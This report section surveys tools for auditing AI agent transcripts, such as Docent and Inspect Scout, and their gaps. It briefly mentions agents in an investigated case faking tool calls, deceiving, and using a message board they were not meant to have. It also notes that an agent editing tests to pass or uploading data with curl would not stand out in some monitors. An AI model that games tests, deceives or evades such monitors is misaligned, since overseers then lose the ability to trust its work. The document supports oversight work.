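Wang and colleagues list 20 publicly reusable tools for agent logs. Twelve handle both single agents and groups, six only single agents, and two (ReDel and AGDebugger) are specifically for groups. The most mature support is for recording what agents do. Wang and colleagues found fewer tools that organise the records afterwards, a step that audits depend on heavily.

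### Trace viewers for developers

LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix show developers what their own applications did. LangSmith is a closed commercial service that displays traces from wrappers and similar markers in the application's code. Langfuse and Phoenix are open source, and Wang and colleagues describe them as tools for tracing and evaluating agents.

Developers usually use existing tools to examine one request or a group of similar ones. Meridian Labs' *Importing Transcripts*, part of the manual for the tool Inspect Scout, explains how to select LangSmith traces by project, tag or time range. It gives similar filters for Phoenix, including session and metadata. These filters suit an auditor who already knows which request went wrong, such as a request that led to an email disclosing too much.

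A trace viewer cannot show information that is missing from the traces, such as which version of data.csv B read or which agent on the Hugging Face message board had given another its assignment.

Other tools can also import traces. When Scout imports from LangSmith, it turns each top-level operation into one transcript and the model and tool calls below it into events in that transcript. If a lost header has split one task into two traces, Scout will presumably import it as two unrelated transcripts.

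### Docent

Docent and Inspect Scout are for people who need to read many transcripts, so they come closer to what an auditor needs. Transluce, an AI research organisation, develops Docent. A user loads data by pointing an AI agent at a folder of transcripts, which Transluce recommends sorting by format first. The user then asks a question in ordinary language and, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, gets a report that cites every run behind each claim.

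A coding agent does this by writing a program called an analysis plan. The program combines database queries with "reading steps", in which a language model reads whatever a query has selected. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example with four steps:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A language model reads each transcript and writes one or two sentences about any mistakes the agent made.
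3. A second query collects the 100 summaries into a single row.
4. A larger model reads that row and sorts the mistakes into five to ten categories.

Each row of a query's result becomes one call to the language model, so step 2 makes 100 calls and step 4 makes one. An auditor can read the program, change it and run it again. Docent reuses stored results for any step that has not changed, so a follow-up question reruns only the changed steps. It can also prompt for approval before each reading step.

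Docent can add citations that link a model's answer to specific transcript passages. If the model reads only part of a transcript, the messages keep their original numbers, so the citations still point to the right place in the full transcript. But if a query asks for messages beyond the end of a transcript, Docent supplies fewer messages than requested without reporting an error. A model that received no messages could then report that it found nothing.

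Docent also hides metadata from the model unless the user includes it. This keeps prompts short, but the metadata may contain the time of each call or the agent's permissions. An auditor who forgets this setting could ask the model about the order of events without giving it the recorded times.

Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't one. An analysis agent made this mistake in the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce recommends having the model measure something in each transcript separately and then comparing the measurements.

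### Inspect Scout

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* can import transcripts from more sources, including LangSmith, Phoenix, Claude Code and several others, and users can write their own import code for anything else. It works much like a classifier sweep. The user writes a scanner, which is either a text pattern or a question for a language model. Scout runs it over every transcript and returns a table of answers, with explanations and references to the messages they are based on.

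For an agent with subagents, Scout builds a tree of spans and scans each agent's conversation separately. If a conversation is too long for the scanning model, Scout divides it into segments that each fill at most 80% of the model's context window. For example, with a 400,000-token window, Scout would divide a 2-million-token transcript into seven segments and then have to combine seven answers into one.

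Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* lists the default rule for each type of answer. The last column of the table applies these rules to an invented transcript in which only the third of seven segments contains tampering.

| Type of answer | Default rule | Combined result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | yes if any segment gives yes | tampering |
| One label | the most common label | no tampering |
| Number, such as severity from 0 to 10 | the average | 1, if the third segment scores 7 and the others 0 |
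| Structured record with several fields | the last segment's answer | no tampering |

These defaults suit descriptions of an agent's general behaviour, but two of them would hide a rare event and a third would make it look minor. The user can change the rule or ask a yes-or-no question. A yes-or-no question keeps the rare event but also keeps every false alarm, and these add up over a long transcript.

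Scout also leaves out what it calls utility agents, which have their own instructions and answer a single request, such as checking a command before the main agent runs it. Evaluators will rarely need these, but the checker's answer may be the only record of whether anyone approved the command. The function that prepares messages for a custom scanner also removes system messages by default, and those often contain the operator's instructions. Auditors who want to know on whose authority an agent acted should restore both the utility agents and the system messages.

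Scout changes quickly, going from version 0.4.25 on April 4 to 0.4.31 on May 6 (Meridian Labs, 2026). A change in April ensured that Scout loads all events when it reads a timeline, which suggests that earlier versions sometimes left some out. An audit report should therefore give the version of each tool as well as the prompts.

Both tools let people label transcripts by hand and compare a model's answers with the labels. This could give an auditor the estimates of precision and recall that the Hugging Face sweeps lacked, if someone has time to do the labelling.

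### The planner example in both tools

Suppose an auditor loads the transcripts of P, A and B to find out whether B read data.csv before A replaced it. By default, Scout scans each agent separately, so no scan covers both A's write and B's read. Scout also does not combine answers across agents. The auditor would have to write a custom scanner that examines the two calls together.

Docent can hold all three transcripts in one run and show them to the model at once. However, it sorts them by start time and doesn't interleave their calls. If A began first, the model reads all of A's calls before any of B's and could easily conclude that the write came first, even though the log doesn't establish that order.

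This approach also stops working with many agents, because a model could not read all their transcripts at once. An auditor would first have to extract the relevant reads and writes, then match them. Docent's queries could probably do the matching if the auditor had already stored an identifier for each message.

### AGDebugger

AGDebugger lets a developer inspect, edit and replay a multi-agent history. If agent B failed after a confusing message from agent A, the developer can rewrite the message and see whether B now succeeds. A trace viewer can show that the message came before the failure, but a replay gives much better evidence that the message caused it.

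Auditors often need evidence of whether changing a suspected cause would change the outcome. Wang and colleagues found that most methods for assigning responsibility rely on what the log shows and do not test this. DoVer, a method they review, tests it by altering suspected messages or plans and rerunning the later stages of the work.

Replaying a run in AGDebugger requires a working copy of the agents and their environment. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had shut down the main model, and nobody could responsibly repeat an attack on another company's servers. Even when replay is possible, one rerun proves little because the model may act differently each time. AGDebugger is therefore most useful for failures inside a contained test. An auditor should keep the original history separate, since an edited one no longer records what happened.

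### Viewers for coding-agent sessions

AgentsView imports, searches and displays the session logs of coding agents. Wang and colleagues describe it as "local-first", meaning that it works primarily on the user's own computer. This would help an investigator who is not allowed to send confidential logs to an outside service. Wang and colleagues list it as a tool for single agents.

*A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula) describes Agent ATO, which draws an agent's work as a timeline. It accepts logs from only one coding agent, Pi, and a Pi extension has to record them while the agent runs. A script then turns the logs into a web page where each rectangle represents one model response and the tool calls it triggered. Colours show whether the agent was finding files, reading, writing or running something, and clicking a rectangle opens its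 details.

The researchers had Pi try to fix the same bug in a photo application ten times, then compared two attempts that changed overlapping parts of the code. One timeline showed the agent repeatedly running tests after edits, while the other showed several edits and no tests. A reader can see this difference in seconds on the timelines but can't see it in the finished code.

In another comparison, two attempts at a different bug both used many tokens. The graph below the timeline showed that one agent had used them for long reasoning and the other for reading large files. An auditor could use the same graph to find calls that returned unusually large amounts of data.

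The colours come from fixed rules, which are predictable but leave gaps. Editing a program and editing its tests both count as writing, so a reader could not tell from the timeline alone that an agent had changed the tests to make them pass. The published rules also have no entry for `curl`, a common command for sending data over the internet. A `curl` upload would appear on the main timeline but not stand out in any of the four coloured views. Kawamoto and colleagues have not yet tested whether Agent ATO reduces the work of comparing runs.

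### The tools against the steps of an audit

In the table, "unknown" means that the descriptions used for this comparison do not settle the point. The feature may still exist.

| Step | LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix | Docent | Inspect Scout | AGDebugger | AgentsView | Agent ATO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Import of foreign formats | unknown | yes, through an AI agent | yes, from several products or with custom code | unknown | session logs of coding agents | no, only Pi |
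| Order across agents | parent spans in LangSmith and Phoenix; Langfuse unknown | sorts transcripts by start time | tree of agents and subagents | unknown | unknown | no, one agent at a time |
| Links through shared files and messages | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | no |
| Compression | unknown | model-written summaries and clusters | one combined answer per agent | unknown | unknown | coloured timelines |
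| Search by meaning | unknown | yes | yes | unknown | has search, type unknown | no |
| Pointers to source records | unknown | citations to passages | references to messages | unknown | unknown | yes, by clicking |
| Stated size limits | unknown | 10,000 rows per query | none known; Meridian Labs advertises "thousands of transcripts" | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Docent and Scout cover the most steps, and an auditor with a few hundred separate transcripts could probably do most of the reading with either one. But none of the tools in the table has a confirmed feature for links through shared files and messages, and the planner example and much of the Hugging Face case depended on those links.

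### What the investigators had to build

On their first visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents build tools for navigating transcripts and marking key events. The first versions of the file decoder, the timestamp estimates, the message tracing and the full sweeps date from the second visit, which lasted two days.

Docent or Scout could probably have displayed the transcripts and run the sweeps, since both can ask a model about each part of a log and link its answers to the supporting entries. Handling the timestamps, file fragments and messages would still have required new code. Both tools use the conversation as their basic unit, but the message board did not consist of conversations. If an investigator had loaded each of the board's 1,200,597 entries into Docent as a separate row, listing them would have taken 121 queries.

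Wijk and colleagues found some errors in their new code for the timestamp method and expect that others remain. Analysis agents wrote the details of most of the patterns for classifying messages, and the investigators are not fully confident that these patterns work as intended.

They had particular trouble finding messages addressed to a specific agent. They started on a good method, which would have compared each message with a list of known agent names, but ran out of time. They instead used a strict rule that they suspect misses many of these messages.

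The survey suggests that others have similar problems. Tools that organise logs do not share a common way to represent them, and most tools that analyse logs serve one narrow purpose. An investigator who combines several tools therefore has to write the code that connects them.

### Four explanations for the gap

People could reasonably disagree about whether what is missing is software, common record formats, or access to data, or whether coding agents may soon supply anything that is missing.

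On their third visit, the investigators had nearly everything they had asked for, but they still had to build a database of messages and revise their timestamp method in two days. The case for software is that tested tools for those jobs would have given them more time to check their findings. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes its own guide to transcript analysis as a first step that leaves questions open.

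Only part of the work would carry over to another case. Estimating a time between two known times and matching a write with a read are general problems, but recognising messages in folder names that begin with "zz" is specific to this case. A reusable tool would need to let investigators define what counts as a message, and then estimate the times and match the writes with reads.

A common format reduces the number of converters needed to connect recording systems to analysis tools. Ten recording systems and eight analysis tools need 80 converters if each pair has its own, but only 18 if they all share a common format. Records in the same format can still differ in meaning, so Wang and colleagues propose "semantic contracts", which would fix what terms such as message, delegation and parent link mean in every system. To find out which fields a given analysis needs, they suggest removing one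 type of record at a time and checking whether the analysis still works.

The Hugging Face case only partly supports this explanation. The transcripts all came from one company, and the investigators do not describe conversion between formats as an obstacle. A format that required a timestamp for every call would have saved the investigators a lot of work, although OpenAI's records already held at least some exact times. A standard also could not have made agents attach identifiers to messages on a board they were not supposed to have.

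For outside investigators, the limit with the most direct evidence is access to records. The first set of transcripts lacked most of the activity related to the attack, and no software could have recovered it. The investigators found the faked tool calls and identified the chief coordinator only after OpenAI gave them more records.

Limited access is a weaker explanation for unfinished audits when a company audits its own agents. OpenAI could search its own systems, but its investigation was still under way while Wijk and colleagues were doing theirs. A search of the transcripts for severe deception was also unfinished when OpenAI's researchers described it to Wijk's team. These delays had several possible causes, but lack of permission to see the data was presumably not the main one.

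The most optimistic explanation is that the gap is closing by itself, because coding agents can write a tool for each investigation. The second visit is good evidence for this, since few teams of three could have written the file decoder, the timestamp code and the sweeps by hand in two days. Transluce has moved in the same direction with its product, Docent. Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends Docent's built-in search and clustering as the main way to work, and instead directs users to plans written by a coding agent.

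But every new program still has to be checked, however quickly it was written, and the investigators were already short of time for that. A shared tool spreads the checking across its users, because an error that one of them finds can be fixed for everyone. Teams that write their own code may also count the same thing differently, which makes their reports harder to compare.

Outside investigators first need access to the records, since the other remedies all depend on it. For anyone who already has them, the evidence favours using tested components to order calls, match messages and estimate completeness, and having coding agents write the parts specific to each case. Docent's analysis plans already divide the work similarly, using fixed software for queries and citations and a new program for each question.

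To test these explanations directly, researchers could give several teams a log and a set of audit questions with known answers. Some teams would have only coding agents, and others would also have the tested components. Half of each group would receive the complete log, and the other half would receive a version with missing transcripts. Comparing the number of correct answers and the hours people spent checking them would show how much the tested components and the complete transcripts each help.
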